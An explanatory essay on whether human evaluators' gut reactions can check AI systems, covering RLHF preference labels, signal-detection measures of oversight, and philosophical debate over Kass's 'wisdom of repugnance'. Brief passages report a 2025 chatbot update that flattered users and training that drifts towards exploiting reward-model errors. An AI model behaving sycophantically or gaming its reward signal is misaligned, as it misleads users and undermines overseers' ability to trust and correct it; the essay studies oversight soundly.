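# Can evaluators' gut reactions serve as a check on AI?

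## What is a gut reaction, and where does it enter AI oversight?

A gut reaction is a fast evaluative feeling that comes before a person can give reasons for it. People who judge the output of AI systems have such feelings constantly. For example, a chatbot's reply may seem ingratiating, or a proposed action may look wrong, and they may work out why only later, or not at all. Developers rely on these people to help train their systems, to judge whether a new version is fit for release, and to stop it when it misbehaves, so it matters in practice how well the feelings track real faults. Philosophers and psychologists were debating the worth of intuition long before AI systems existed.

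Psychologists define gut reactions in slightly different ways. In *The New Synthesis in Moral Psychology* (2007), Haidt described moral intuition as a fast, automatic process in which a feeling of good or bad, like or dislike, comes to mind without any awareness of weighing evidence or drawing an inference. In *We Know More Than We Can Tell* (2023), Gigerenzer adds that the feeling must rest on long experience. By his definition, a native speaker who senses that "I could not agree to you" is bad English has an intuition, but a beginner who happens to dislike the sentence does not. Haidt's broader definition suits AI oversight better because many evaluators are new to what they judge. The experience behind a reaction ought to affect how much weight it gets, and the definition should not settle that in advance.

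Negative gut reactions, from mild unease to disgust and outrage, are called aversion. They matter most for oversight because they make people object. An evaluator is anyone whose judgement of an AI output helps to train, approve or stop a system. An oversight signal is a human response that developers or operators use to detect or correct bad behaviour. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor a system and gives them the means to intervene. A user who winces at a reply and closes the window has had a gut reaction, but developers and operators are unlikely to learn of it.

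### The feeling, the judgement and the act

"People reacted badly to the output" can mean that they felt aversion. It can also mean that they judged the output harmful or false, perhaps because of that feeling, or that they did something that left a record, such as choosing the other answer, refusing a request or filing a complaint. Even specialists switch between these meanings. In *Gut Feelings*, Gigerenzer (2008) called an intuition a judgement "strong enough to act upon", but he later defined it as a feeling.

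An experiment by Thalia Wheatley and Haidt separated the feeling from the judgement. They hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust at a neutral word, "take" for half of them and "often" for the rest. The subjects then condemned moral violations more harshly when the story contained their word. One story involved no wrongdoing, only a student council president named Dan who picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. Most of the people who felt disgust at Dan overrode it and judged that he had done nothing wrong. A third said he had done something wrong to some degree, which nobody without the disgust did, and a few invented reasons ("It just seems like he's up to something"). People with the same feeling reached opposite judgements, and the feeling gave them no information about Dan.

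People can also act without a gut feeling, or have one and not act on it. Experts comparing answers to legal questions for *JudgmentBench* (2026) could not call a tie and were told to pick one "even if it feels like a coin toss". Such a pick is recorded in exactly the same way as one made out of strong dislike. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found an evaluator who had scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. It is hard to believe that those scores reflected any feeling about the greeting. Most of the corporate managers whom Gigerenzer studied admitted to defensive decisions, in which they felt that one option was best but recommended another that was safer for their careers. On average, they said they did this in 30 to 40% of their important professional decisions. An evaluator who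 cannot explain an uneasy feeling may well keep quiet about it, also to protect their career.

Most studies of AI evaluation measure only the judgements evaluators record, partly because collecting their reasons takes much longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took a median of about 48 seconds to record a judgement of one item, while talking through their reasons afterwards took around five minutes. Forty-eight seconds is also long enough to think, so even a quick label can mix gut reaction with reasoning. And when a study finds that evaluators let a fault through, it shows only that they did not object, and they may still have felt that something was off.

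### Four points of entry

Gut reactions enter earliest in training. An evaluator sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic described how crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one or, in a separate exercise, the more harmful one. The researchers largely left it to the workers' own intuitions to define those words. They did so on purpose: human feedback has its greatest advantage, they argued, where people's intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". The thumbs-down button in a chat app is a cruder relative of the preference label. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fed thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes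 into the training of an April 2025 update, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). (Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.)

Gut reactions also enter oversight through expert testing before release. Experienced model designers at OpenAI spend time with each new model in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". They describe their reactions to the people who decide on the launch, whereas preference labels go into a dataset.

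Gut reactions can also enter the oversight of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in steps using tools such as a command line or an email account. Some agents ask for permission before risky steps. For example, a coding agent might ask to delete a folder it describes as unused, and the developer might click "deny" because of a bad feeling about the folder's name. Gaube and colleagues would count this as real-time oversight, in which a person halts, modifies or overrides a single output before harm occurs. An approval rate measures the share of such requests that people approve, but not how often they had doubts when deciding.

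After a model is released, public outrage reaches its developer through posts, complaints and press coverage, mostly from people with no formal oversight role. This outrage becomes an oversight signal only if the developer is watching and can still act. OpenAI finished rolling out the April 2025 update on a Friday, monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend, and began withdrawing the update on Monday because it flattered people. Reactions at this stage can come from far more people than any test before launch could include, but by then users have already encountered the fault.

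### How a choice becomes a reward

Preference labels are the most indirect way for an evaluator's feelings to affect an AI model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the stages of RLHF, the training procedure that uses these labels. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Evaluators then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

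Liu and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a real pair. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The evaluator prefers the second answer, but the label does not show whether the evaluator knew the right name or just liked the more careful tone.

To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward *r*, and that the chance of an evaluator choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

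$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

With equal rewards the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Training looks for the rewards that make people's actual choices most probable. If 73 of 100 evaluators chose A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. In practice few people judge any one pair, so the reward model has to generalise from features that many pairs share.

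The size of the reward gap depends on how consistently people choose, not on how strongly they feel. If every evaluator mildly prefers A, the formula yields the same large gap as if B had horrified them all. Anthropic's interface let crowdworkers indicate how strong their preference was, but *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Comparisons also reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of both answers, or subtracting 10, leaves every probability the same. An evaluator who finds both answers repellent therefore can't express that by choosing between them, but could with a thumbs-down.

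In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to favor the kinds of answers that scored well. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the language model may drift into answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Those errors can include the evaluators' own. If people reliably prefer flattery, the reward model learns to score it highly, even in answers that no person will ever read. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the evaluators' choices, but it relies on the same formula.

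In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes RLHF as now only one component of this kind of training, alongside fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics. He reserves human preference mainly for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. For these, a gut reaction may be most of what an evaluator has to go on.

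### Hits, false alarms and rare faults

Anyone who knows which outputs were bad can score an evaluator's objections. The hit rate is the share of bad outputs that provoke an objection, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that provoke one. People tend to forget the base rate, or prevalence, which is the share of all outputs that are bad.

Suppose an evaluator reads 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad, and flags every one that arouses aversion. The evaluator feels aversion to 60% of the bad outputs and 5% of the 9,900 acceptable ones. That makes 60 correct flags and 495 false alarms, so about 11% of the flags are correct, and 40 bad outputs pass. The feeling is informative, since a flagged output is about eleven times as likely to be bad as one drawn at random. But a developer who assumed every flagged output was bad would be wrong about 89% of the time. If 1,000 of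 the outputs were bad instead of 100, the same rates would make 57% of the flags correct.

Overall accuracy is a poor summary of this. The evaluator in the example classifies about 95% of the outputs correctly, and someone who never objected to anything would score 99%. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that a single accuracy score mixes up two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the evaluator tells bad outputs from acceptable ones, whatever their readiness to object. The decision criterion is how strong the evidence or feeling must be before they object. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas for sensitivity, *d′*, and criterion, *c*, in terms of the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *FA*:

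$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(FA)\big)$$

Here *z* turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes about −1.64. The evaluator in the example has a sensitivity of 1.90 and a criterion of 0.70, and the positive sign of the criterion means a reluctance to object. Holding sensitivity at 1.90 and moving only the criterion gives very different results for the same 10,000 outputs:

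| Evaluator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Bad outputs flagged | Acceptable outputs flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to object | 90% | 27% | 90 | about 2,660 | 3% |
| As in the example | 60% | 5% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| Slow to object | 33% | 1% | 33 | 99 | 25% |

All three distinguish good outputs from bad equally well, so a developer should choose among them according to the stakes. In the middle row there are about eight false alarms for each hit, so stopping every flagged output is worthwhile only if letting a bad one through does more than about eight times as much harm as stopping an acceptable one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes both over-reliance on AI and reflexive suspicion of it as setting the criterion wrongly for the stakes, and notes that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion.

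Chen and colleagues found a case of this with AI models as overseers. The five overseers between them caught at least 99% of planted errors, but the most suspicious one also rejected 58% of correct recommendations, and 96% when the recommendations came with a long account of how carefully someone had checked them. A human evaluator who disliked everything would also have a high catch rate, simply by rejecting every recommendation.

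### What "reliable" could mean

Someone who calls gut reactions reliable may mean that they are accurate, stable, shared between people or constant over time. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

Accuracy matters most for catching faults, meaning that evaluators should feel aversion to bad outputs but not to acceptable ones. Testing accuracy requires a standard other than the reaction itself. The crowdworkers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* had instructions to reward honesty, yet they often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Clicking a link would have exposed the fault, but feeling that the reply was good did not prompt them to check.

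A reaction is stable if the same person has it again when they see the same output a little later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 cases. Even perfect stability would not establish accuracy. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and so consistently judges the wrong quality.

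Whether evaluators' reactions should agree depends on the evaluators' role. The Anthropic researchers and their crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of choices, which the researchers called poor. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes evaluators who stand in for the designers, evaluators who supply evidence, and evaluators who have some authority of their own because they represent the public. Agreement is a sensible test for those who stand in for the designers or supply evidence on a matter of fact, but a bad one when the aim is to learn what a population thinks or to let it decide, because the spread of reactions is then part of the answer. The basic Bradley-Terry model, however, assumes that everyone has the same preferences.

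Constancy over time means constancy over months of work or thousands of outputs, so a three-day retest is little evidence of it. A gradual change in how evaluators react to the same kind of output is called drift, whatever its cause. Anthropic's researchers may have seen drift when comparable models received different scores than in an earlier test. They pointed mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but they also raised the possibility that their crowdworkers' expectations had changed, since the crowdworkers had by then spent most of their time with better models.

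## Is repugnance evidence that something is wrong?

Measuring how accurate an evaluator's aversion is requires knowing independently which outputs were bad. Ethical questions often have no established answers to check against. Two people who disagree about cloning a human being can't look up who is right, so they can't check whose feelings were accurate. Philosophers have therefore had to argue about whether repugnance, meaning strong moral aversion, is any guide to right and wrong. Much of that argument goes back to early 1997, when scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep.

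### The case for heeding repugnance

Dolly was a clone of an adult ewe, and the news set off a debate about cloning people. Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, expanded an essay that he had published the year before in *The New Republic*. Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist at the University of Chicago, wanted a ban on human cloning, and he argued roughly as follows:

1. Revulsion is not an argument, and people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them.
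2. In crucial cases, however, repugnance expresses a deep wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words.
3. Repugnance at human cloning is one of those cases.
4. Widespread repugnance is prima facie evidence of a violation (evidence that stands unless someone rebuts it), so the burden of argument falls entirely on people who would dismiss it as timidity or superstition.

Kass supports the second premise with a list of examples: father-daughter incest even with consent, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape, and murder. Few people could fully justify their horror at these things, and nobody thinks less of the horror for that. Kass even distrusts people who explain what is wrong with incest purely by the genetic risks of inbreeding. But anyone can explain that rape and murder do terrible harm to their victims, so those examples show only that people may condemn something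 without a *complete* argument, not that repugnance is enough when they have no argument at all. Consensual incest and the treatment of corpses are better examples for Kass, but they are also the ones that people dispute.

*Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance* (McConnell and Kennett, 2016) compares Kass's view with that of the psychologist Haidt. It recounts interviews in which Haidt and a colleague told people about taboo acts that harmed nobody, such as consensual sex between siblings. Many kept insisting that the act was wrong after conceding that none of their reasons applied, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. Kass could take this as wisdom that people can't defend with arguments, while a sceptic could take it as a feeling that has no justification. The interviews are compatible with either interpretation.

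On the third premise, Kass thinks cloning repels people because they feel "immediately and without argument" that it violates things they rightly hold dear, not merely because it is strange or new. His main evidence is the variety of people who react this way, including believers and atheists, humanists and scientists, and even Ian Wilmut, whose team made Dolly and who said he would find cloning a person offensive. But a practice can also repel a wide variety of people just because it is new. McConnell and Kennett point out that Kass needs repugnance at a violation to feel different from repugnance at something new, and that he gives no reason to think it does.

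The fourth premise combines the claim that repugnance is evidence of wrongness with the claim that defenders of a repugnant practice should carry the whole burden of argument. The first can be true without the second, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 new practices are seriously wrong, and that most people feel repugnance at 8 of those 10. If they also feel it at 40% of the 90 harmless ones, that is 36 false alarms, and a practice that repels people has an 18% chance of being wrong. Repugnance is then evidence, since it raises the chance from 10% to 18%, but it would be odd to make the defenders of every such practice carry the whole burden. If people feel repugnance at only 5% of the harmless practices, the chance is 64%, and Kass's rule begins to look reasonable. His rule therefore depends on a low false-alarm rate for *new* practices, and his list of ancient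 horrors is not evidence about that rate.

Kass says that the wisdom of repugnance "can be partially articulated", and he spends most of his essay giving arguments against human cloning. Wilmut's team transferred 277 nuclei to get one live lamb, so Kass argues that a first attempt on humans would be a dangerous experiment on a child who could not consent. He also argues that a clone would grow up with a genotype "that has already lived" and would be compared with the original. In his view, parents who select a child's entire genetic make-up would be manufacturing the child and exercising a kind of despotism over it, even if they meant well.

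Readers can assess these arguments without feeling repugnance. It isn't obvious that repugnance adds anything if the arguments are good, but Kass wants it to count even if they are bad. McConnell and Kennett find him ambiguous about whether repugnance shows people what to value or warns them of threats to what they have come to value by other means. On the second reading, repugnance is a kind of alarm, and people can check what triggered it.

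Mary Midgley, a British philosopher, defended something close to the alarm reading. In *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000), she argued that people find their way in the world partly by using their emotions to make distinctions. The gut sense that something is repugnant, which she called the "yuk factor", sometimes turns out to rest on legitimate objections that people can in time spell out and weigh, then endorse or dismiss. She thought they should not dismiss it at the outset as "mere feeling", because people reason *with* their emotions rather than through a separate faculty that governs them. Rejecting a feeling before examining it therefore discards part of their reasoning.

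The Belgian Blue is a breed of cattle so muscular that vets deliver most of its calves by caesarean. A visitor to a farm might be disgusted by both the animals' bulging veins and the way they give birth. If the visitor tried to say what was wrong, they would probably find no reason for the first reaction except that the veins look nasty. The second reaction is supported by a real objection, that farmers keep producing animals that can't give birth unaided because those animals yield more meat.

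Midgley claims much less for repugnance than Kass does. Kass lets the part of a feeling that nobody can explain count against a practice indefinitely. Midgley thinks we should examine an unexplained feeling, and that we may reject it once we have. She says only that such feelings "sometimes" lead to good objections, which could mean rarely. A feeling that leads to a good objection one time in fifty is worth examining when that takes little effort, but it is a poor reason to delay anything important.

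### The historical record

*Hiding from Humanity* (2004), by the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is probably the best-known attack on disgust as a basis for law. Nussbaum argues that disgust expresses people's discomfort at being animals that decay and die, and that they relieve it by projecting sliminess, stench and contamination onto groups they want to keep beneath them. Dominant groups have done this to Jews, women, gay men and people of low caste, who had done nothing to deserve it. She contrasts disgust with indignation, which involves a belief that someone has done harm. Other people can check that belief, whereas feeling contaminated by a neighbour's existence gives them no comparable claim to check.

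Kass's main evidence about cloning is how widely people share the reaction, but wide agreement is poor evidence wherever a whole society has learned the same prejudice. McConnell and Kennett also cite a 1912 speech in the British House of Commons, in which Viscount Helmsley argued against votes for women partly on the ground that the militant suffragettes would dominate politics. He said it was "not cricket" for women to use force, and "little short of nauseating and disgusting to the whole sex". Many people shared the feeling, including women. Majorities also felt repugnance at interracial marriage.

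One reply is that other emotions have no better record. Anger has driven mobs to kill innocent people, but few philosophers conclude that anger never responds to real injustice. The philosopher Victor Kumar argues along these lines in *Foul Behavior* that sceptics have not shown disgust to be more problematic than the other emotions involved in morality. This comparison counts against rejecting disgust alone, but it doesn't make any particular disgust reaction more trustworthy. Nussbaum, by contrasting disgust with indignation, tries to identify exactly what makes disgust worse.

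Another reply is that examples of mistaken repugnance don't show how often repugnance is mistaken. People remember disgust at suffragettes because it now looks absurd. They don't keep track of the times when repugnance at torture or grave robbing was right, because nobody has changed their mind about those. Even with many false alarms, the false-alarm rate could be low if there were far more occasions when one could have occurred.

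This reply is sound, but it works best for old and familiar wrongs. In his blog post *How Wise Is Repugnance?* (Bet On It, first published by Econlib in 2009), the economist Bryan Caplan lists things that people once found repugnant and were right to accept, among them vaccination, dissection, caesareans, religious toleration and interracial marriage. He agrees that nobody should demand perfect reliability, but objects that repugnance is "habitually unreliable". Nearly everything on his list was at some point a new practice or involved people whom the disgusted person did not know well. Human cloning belongs with these cases, where repugnance has a bad record.

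Midgley's test fits the record better than Kass's rule does. Helmsley's speech included an objection that anyone could spell out, which was that some suffragettes used violence. Other members could weigh that objection, but it applied only to violence. It gave no reason to deny the vote to women in general, and the nausea could not provide one either.

### An alarm for disease

Philosophers have also used the origins of disgust to argue against treating repugnance as evidence of wrongness. Some researchers trace disgust to the reflex of spitting out bitter, poisonous food, and others to a system for avoiding infection. In *Yuck!* (2011), the philosopher Daniel Kelly combines the two accounts. He argues that natural selection fused a defence against poisons with a defence against parasites, and that human groups later used the resulting emotion to enforce their norms and set themselves apart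 from outsiders. He concludes that disgust at an act or a person should carry no weight in moral judgment.

The argument combines two complaints that need separate answers. The first is that disgust produces many false alarms. Refusing good meat means losing a meal, but eating bad meat can be fatal, so it is safer to refuse too often. In signal detection terms, disgust has a lax decision criterion. False alarms are not a serious problem by themselves. A smoke alarm that sometimes goes off over burnt toast is still useful if it is more likely to go off when there is a fire than when there isn't, and if its owner checks for a fire before calling the fire brigade.

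The second complaint, about sensitivity, is that even if disgust is good at distinguishing rotten meat from fresh, there is no clear reason to expect it to distinguish wrong acts from permissible ones. Drawing on Kelly's work, McConnell and Kennett warn that the fear of contamination attaches too readily to outsiders, and that culturally learned associations, for example between homosexuality and contamination, can produce disgust that people would reject on reflection. If disgust responds to strangeness and rumoured contamination, changing the criterion won't make it a good detector of wrongdoing.

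An emotion can come to serve a purpose for which it did not evolve. The philosopher Alexandra Plakias suggests that moral disgust protects against *social* contagion. People copy each other's bad behaviour, and someone who feels disgust at a norm violation is less likely to imitate it. On this account, disgust protects people from bad conduct roughly as it protects them from germs, and its evolutionary history counts in its favour because it has always been good at making people avoid things that spread.

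Fischer, in *Disgust as Heuristic*, rejects both the descriptive and the normative side of this theory. He questions whether we should move so directly from germs and poisons to social counterparts. He also thinks the theory is unnecessary, because disgust could be a moral heuristic, a rough mental shortcut, and have some value as evidence even if it tracks no special kind of wrong. Another limitation of Plakias's account is that if disgust stops people from copying norm violations, it will support whatever norms they have. In 1912 it would have discouraged women from copying the suffragettes. Her theory explains how disgust could be useful to a society with good norms, but it doesn't show that people can use disgust to tell good norms from bad ones.

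### When has repugnance misfired?

It is fairly clear that fear misfires when there is no danger. Empathy misfires when the other person doesn't feel what the empathiser supposes, and ordinary disgust may misfire when its object can't contaminate anyone. It is much harder to say when moral repugnance misfires, except that it does so when the act isn't wrong, and whether the act is wrong is the question in dispute.

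This is a serious difficulty for Kass, because he thinks repugnance sometimes misleads. McConnell and Kennett quote him accepting that surgeons must overcome a natural repugnance at cutting into a body in order to save it. So reason may overrule repugnance at surgery but not at cloning, and he gives no rule for telling such cases apart. When other people don't share his reaction, he tends to treat this as a defect in them, writing that "Shallow are the souls that have forgotten how to shudder". Someone who reasons this way can't learn from other people's calm that their own repugnance was mistaken. Kass's disgust also extends well beyond cloning. McConnell and Kennett note that in an earlier book it led him to condemn licking ice cream in public.

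Kumar's qualified defence of disgust allows that it can be misplaced. According to Journal Entries' *Foul Behavior with Victor Kumar* (2021), a podcast episode about his paper, he holds that disgust is a fitting response to wrongs that "pollute" social relationships by eroding people's shared expectations of trust. Suppose a man sells his friends' secrets to a newspaper, and others in the circle become guarded with each other. On Kumar's view, disgust fits what he did. Disgust at two men holding hands does not fit, because they have betrayed nobody's trust. Anyone can investigate whether an act damages trust, and so can discover that disgust at it was misplaced.

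This gain has a drawback that Kass would not accept. To know that the disgust fits, people have to find out what the act does to trust, and once they know that, they have an ordinary reason to condemn it. Kumar's condition also doesn't obviously cover cloning. Kass worries that a clone's family relations would be confused, which might affect trust within the family, but he would have to show this. Such a reaction may also not be disgust at all. Psychologists have found that in everyday speech "disgusted" often means something close to angry. If the friends are angry at the betrayal, the reliable emotion Kumar describes may be anger rather than disgust.

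### Stray disgust in the laboratory

McConnell and Kennett also object that morally irrelevant things can cause disgust and so distort judgement. They cite Wheatley and Haidt's hypnosis experiment, and another in which people who filled in a questionnaire at a filthy desk gave harsher moral judgements than people at a clean one. If findings like these held up in general, the cleanliness of an evaluator's office could affect their moral verdicts.

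They hold up poorly. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment*, collected every experiment they could find in which researchers induced disgust that had nothing to do with the acts people were judging. They found 51 such studies, with 5,102 participants in all, and 50 of the studies tested whether the disgust made moral judgements harsher. They expressed the results as *d*, the difference between the average judgements of the disgusted group and the control group, in standard deviations:

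| Studies | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Published (31) | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Unpublished (19) | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published, after correction for publication bias | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect. With a *d* of 0.11, a randomly chosen person from the disgusted group would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. Landy and Goodwin estimate that disgust explains 0.3% of the variation in people's judgements.

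The last row corrects for publication bias, which means that studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Small studies produce the most erratic results, so in an unbiased literature about as many of them should fall below the average as above it. Among the published studies, too many of the small ones fell above. Landy and Goodwin used a standard procedure to estimate how many studies were missing below the average, in this case ten, and fill them in. The effect then vanished. They argue that even the 0.11 may be too high, because many of the experiments gave participants a reason for real moral disapproval. Participants may have been annoyed with researchers who seated them at a greasy desk or exposed them to a foul-smelling spray.

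There were two exceptions. Nasty tastes and smells had a larger effect than pictures, while imagined disgust had almost none. Disgust also pushed judgements towards condemnation (*d* = 0.21) in 13 studies that asked people to judge innocent acts, like that of the student council president in the hypnosis experiment. This effect was again larger in the published studies than in the unpublished ones, and Landy and Goodwin treat it as preliminary.

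Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, who ran several of the original experiments, disputed the interpretation in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*, and Landy and Goodwin (2015) defended it in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*. A newer meta-analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), combined 101 studies and found an effect of 0.40 on a nearly identical scale. This supports the original experimenters less than it first appears to, because 49 of the studies were correlational and the search covered only peer-reviewed publications, which is a poor way to settle a dispute about unpublished ones. Studies of temporary disgust gave an effect of 0.30. Eight studies tested stray disgust most directly, since the disgust was directed at nobody and the judgement was about somebody else,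 and they gave an effect of −0.03. When the disgust was directed at other people, the effect was 0.68.

People who are easily disgusted judge others more harshly. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.23, based on data from more than 72,000 people. But the cause may be a general tendency to react strongly rather than disgust itself. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports that people prone to various other feelings are also harsher moral judges, and that people prone to disgust give more extreme evaluations of things unrelated to morality.

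These results make it harder for Kass's critics to argue that stray disgust, such as disgust at a dirty desk, corrupts moral judgement. But they don't show whether repugnance is a good guide, because Kass was talking about the repugnance people feel at the act itself, which the experiments were designed to exclude. Landy and Goodwin mention one finding that comes closer to his claim. Researchers gave people dilemmas in which someone could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. The best predictor of people's judgements was which choice they thought would do less harm, rather than the balance between their disgust and their sympathy. If that is typical, people already give their repugnance less authority than Kass would like, even in his favourite example.

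### Repugnance with training

McConnell and Kennett take a middle position. They accept that intuition sometimes beats deliberation, and borrow an example from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Emily has always believed that she should do a doctorate in chemistry. The programme makes her restless and sad, and she leaves it, thinking herself lazy and irrational. She understands only later that her feelings were a response to work that never suited her. Kass might welcome this as a case in which feelings were a better guide than arguments.

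In McConnell and Kennett's version, Emily later realises that she was restless because she had absorbed stereotypes about women in science, and she regrets leaving. Up to the moment she quits, she feels exactly the same in both stories, so she can't tell from the feeling which story she is in. A gut reaction that later proves right may therefore still not have been enough to settle the matter at the time.

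Whether repugnance is evidence may depend on where the feeling came from and whether anyone checks it. McConnell and Kennett use a distinction from the philosopher Karen Jones. A shark is a "reason-tracker": its instincts usually lead it to do what it has reason to do, but it has no concept of a reason, and it will keep taking baited hooks. A "reason-responder" can step back from an impulse, ask whether it points to anything worthwhile, and adjust. For example, a trainee surgeon at first discounts the disgust she feels at each operation because she knows why she is cutting. Over time the disgust fades, and her intuitions come to fit the operating theatre because she reflected on them.

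They conclude that an intuition has authority only if reflection and experience have trained it and it remains open to review. For the review, they adopt three policies that other philosophers derived from research on what people consider wise: giving reasons for one's judgements, expecting to be wrong sometimes, and listening to people who disagree. Repugnance at a new technology fails the first condition almost by definition, since nobody could have trained a reaction to something that did not exist. They say repugnance can "alert us to the need to proceed with caution" but can't settle the question.

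Kass could answer that his critics assume what they need to prove, because they use reason to judge repugnance and he denies that reason is competent to do this in the crucial cases. They respond that he is inconsistent, since he appeals to what most people feel about cloning but not to what most people also think, which is that a wise person gives reasons and admits mistakes. That is a fair point against Kass, though it would not trouble someone who trusted their own repugnance and did not care who shared it.

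A harder problem is that reflection can train intuitions badly. McConnell and Kennett cite Huckleberry Finn, who can think only of reasons to turn in Jim, a man escaping slavery, but helps him out of compassion. Had Huck trained his feelings to match his reflections, he would have become a worse person. Hearing from people outside his own society might have saved him from this, which is presumably why McConnell and Kennett insist on listening to people who disagree. Conscientious reflection is therefore not enough, because the training also has to include some contact with the facts. The psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Railton disagree about how often moral intuitions get that kind of training.

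McConnell and Kennett show that an untrained reaction can't settle whether something is wrong, but it may still be a reason to ask, as it is for Midgley. They say themselves that repugnance should always prompt further reflection.

### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise a human egg outside the body, is the usual candidate for a case where people felt repugnance at a new technology and time showed who was right. Ball (2015) describes some of the early coverage. Three years after Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe reported the first successful fertilisation of a human egg in culture, the *New York Times* ran an article titled "The Frankenstein myth becomes reality". When the British government set out plans to regulate embryo research in 1987, the newspaper *Today* wrote of a clamp on "Frankenstein scientists", and the *Sun* printed a still from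 a Frankenstein film. Headlines show what editors expected readers to respond to, so they are weaker evidence than a poll would be of how many readers felt repugnance.

Acceptance of assisted reproduction is easier to document. According to Kass, tens of thousands of people were using more than 200 assisted-reproduction clinics in the United States by 1998. *Leon Kass, The Wisdom of Repugnance (1997)*, a set of 2010 course notes from the College of Charleston, attributes over 1% of American births, more than 50,000 babies a year, to assisted reproduction.

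Caplan gives four conditions under which people should discount repugnance: the thing is unfamiliar, it involves bodily fluids or the inside of the body, other people are encouraging the reaction, and people easily get used to the thing. IVF is his example of the last. He says the procedure is repugnant to describe, but seeing happy parents with their baby shows that the original reaction was foolish. He thinks human cloning meets all four conditions, so he would discount repugnance at that too.

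The first three conditions are sensible, because each is a way for people to feel repugnance at something harmless. But meeting them doesn't show that a practice is acceptable. Cannibalism meets all three, since it is unfamiliar to nearly everyone, it involves the inside of the body, and people reinforce each other's horror of it. The fourth condition is more doubtful. A reader of Caplan's blog objected that soldiers on the Eastern Front in the Second World War got used to committing atrocities and wrote home to boast of them. The answer is in Caplan's own explanation that people often get used to a thing *because* they learn that it is less bad than they had imagined. In that case, what they learned counts against the original repugnance, and how quickly they adjust is only a rough sign that they learned something. For cloning, Caplan had only predicted that people would adjust.

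Kass sees the same history as a loss. He writes that people have been "softened up" by films, jokes and familiarity with IVF and surrogacy, and he quotes Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov: "man gets used to everything". He thinks IVF began turning the begetting of children into manufacture, though he does not say outright that it is wrong and believes that cloning differs from it in essential ways. He recalls that opponents of IVF with donor sperm warned that the same principles would one day justify cloning, and that defenders replied that society could draw the necessary distinctions. He complains that defenders of cloning now cite IVF as a precedent without drawing them. He suggests that if IVF leads by consistent steps to something terrible, perhaps people should reconsider IVF.

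Both men expected people to get used to IVF, so the fact that people did doesn't show which man was right. A more useful question is what the early repugnance was about and whether events justified it. Some people presumably feared that IVF would produce damaged or unloved children. The happy families Caplan describes are good evidence against that fear, and they gave anyone whose aversion rested on it a reason to give up the aversion.

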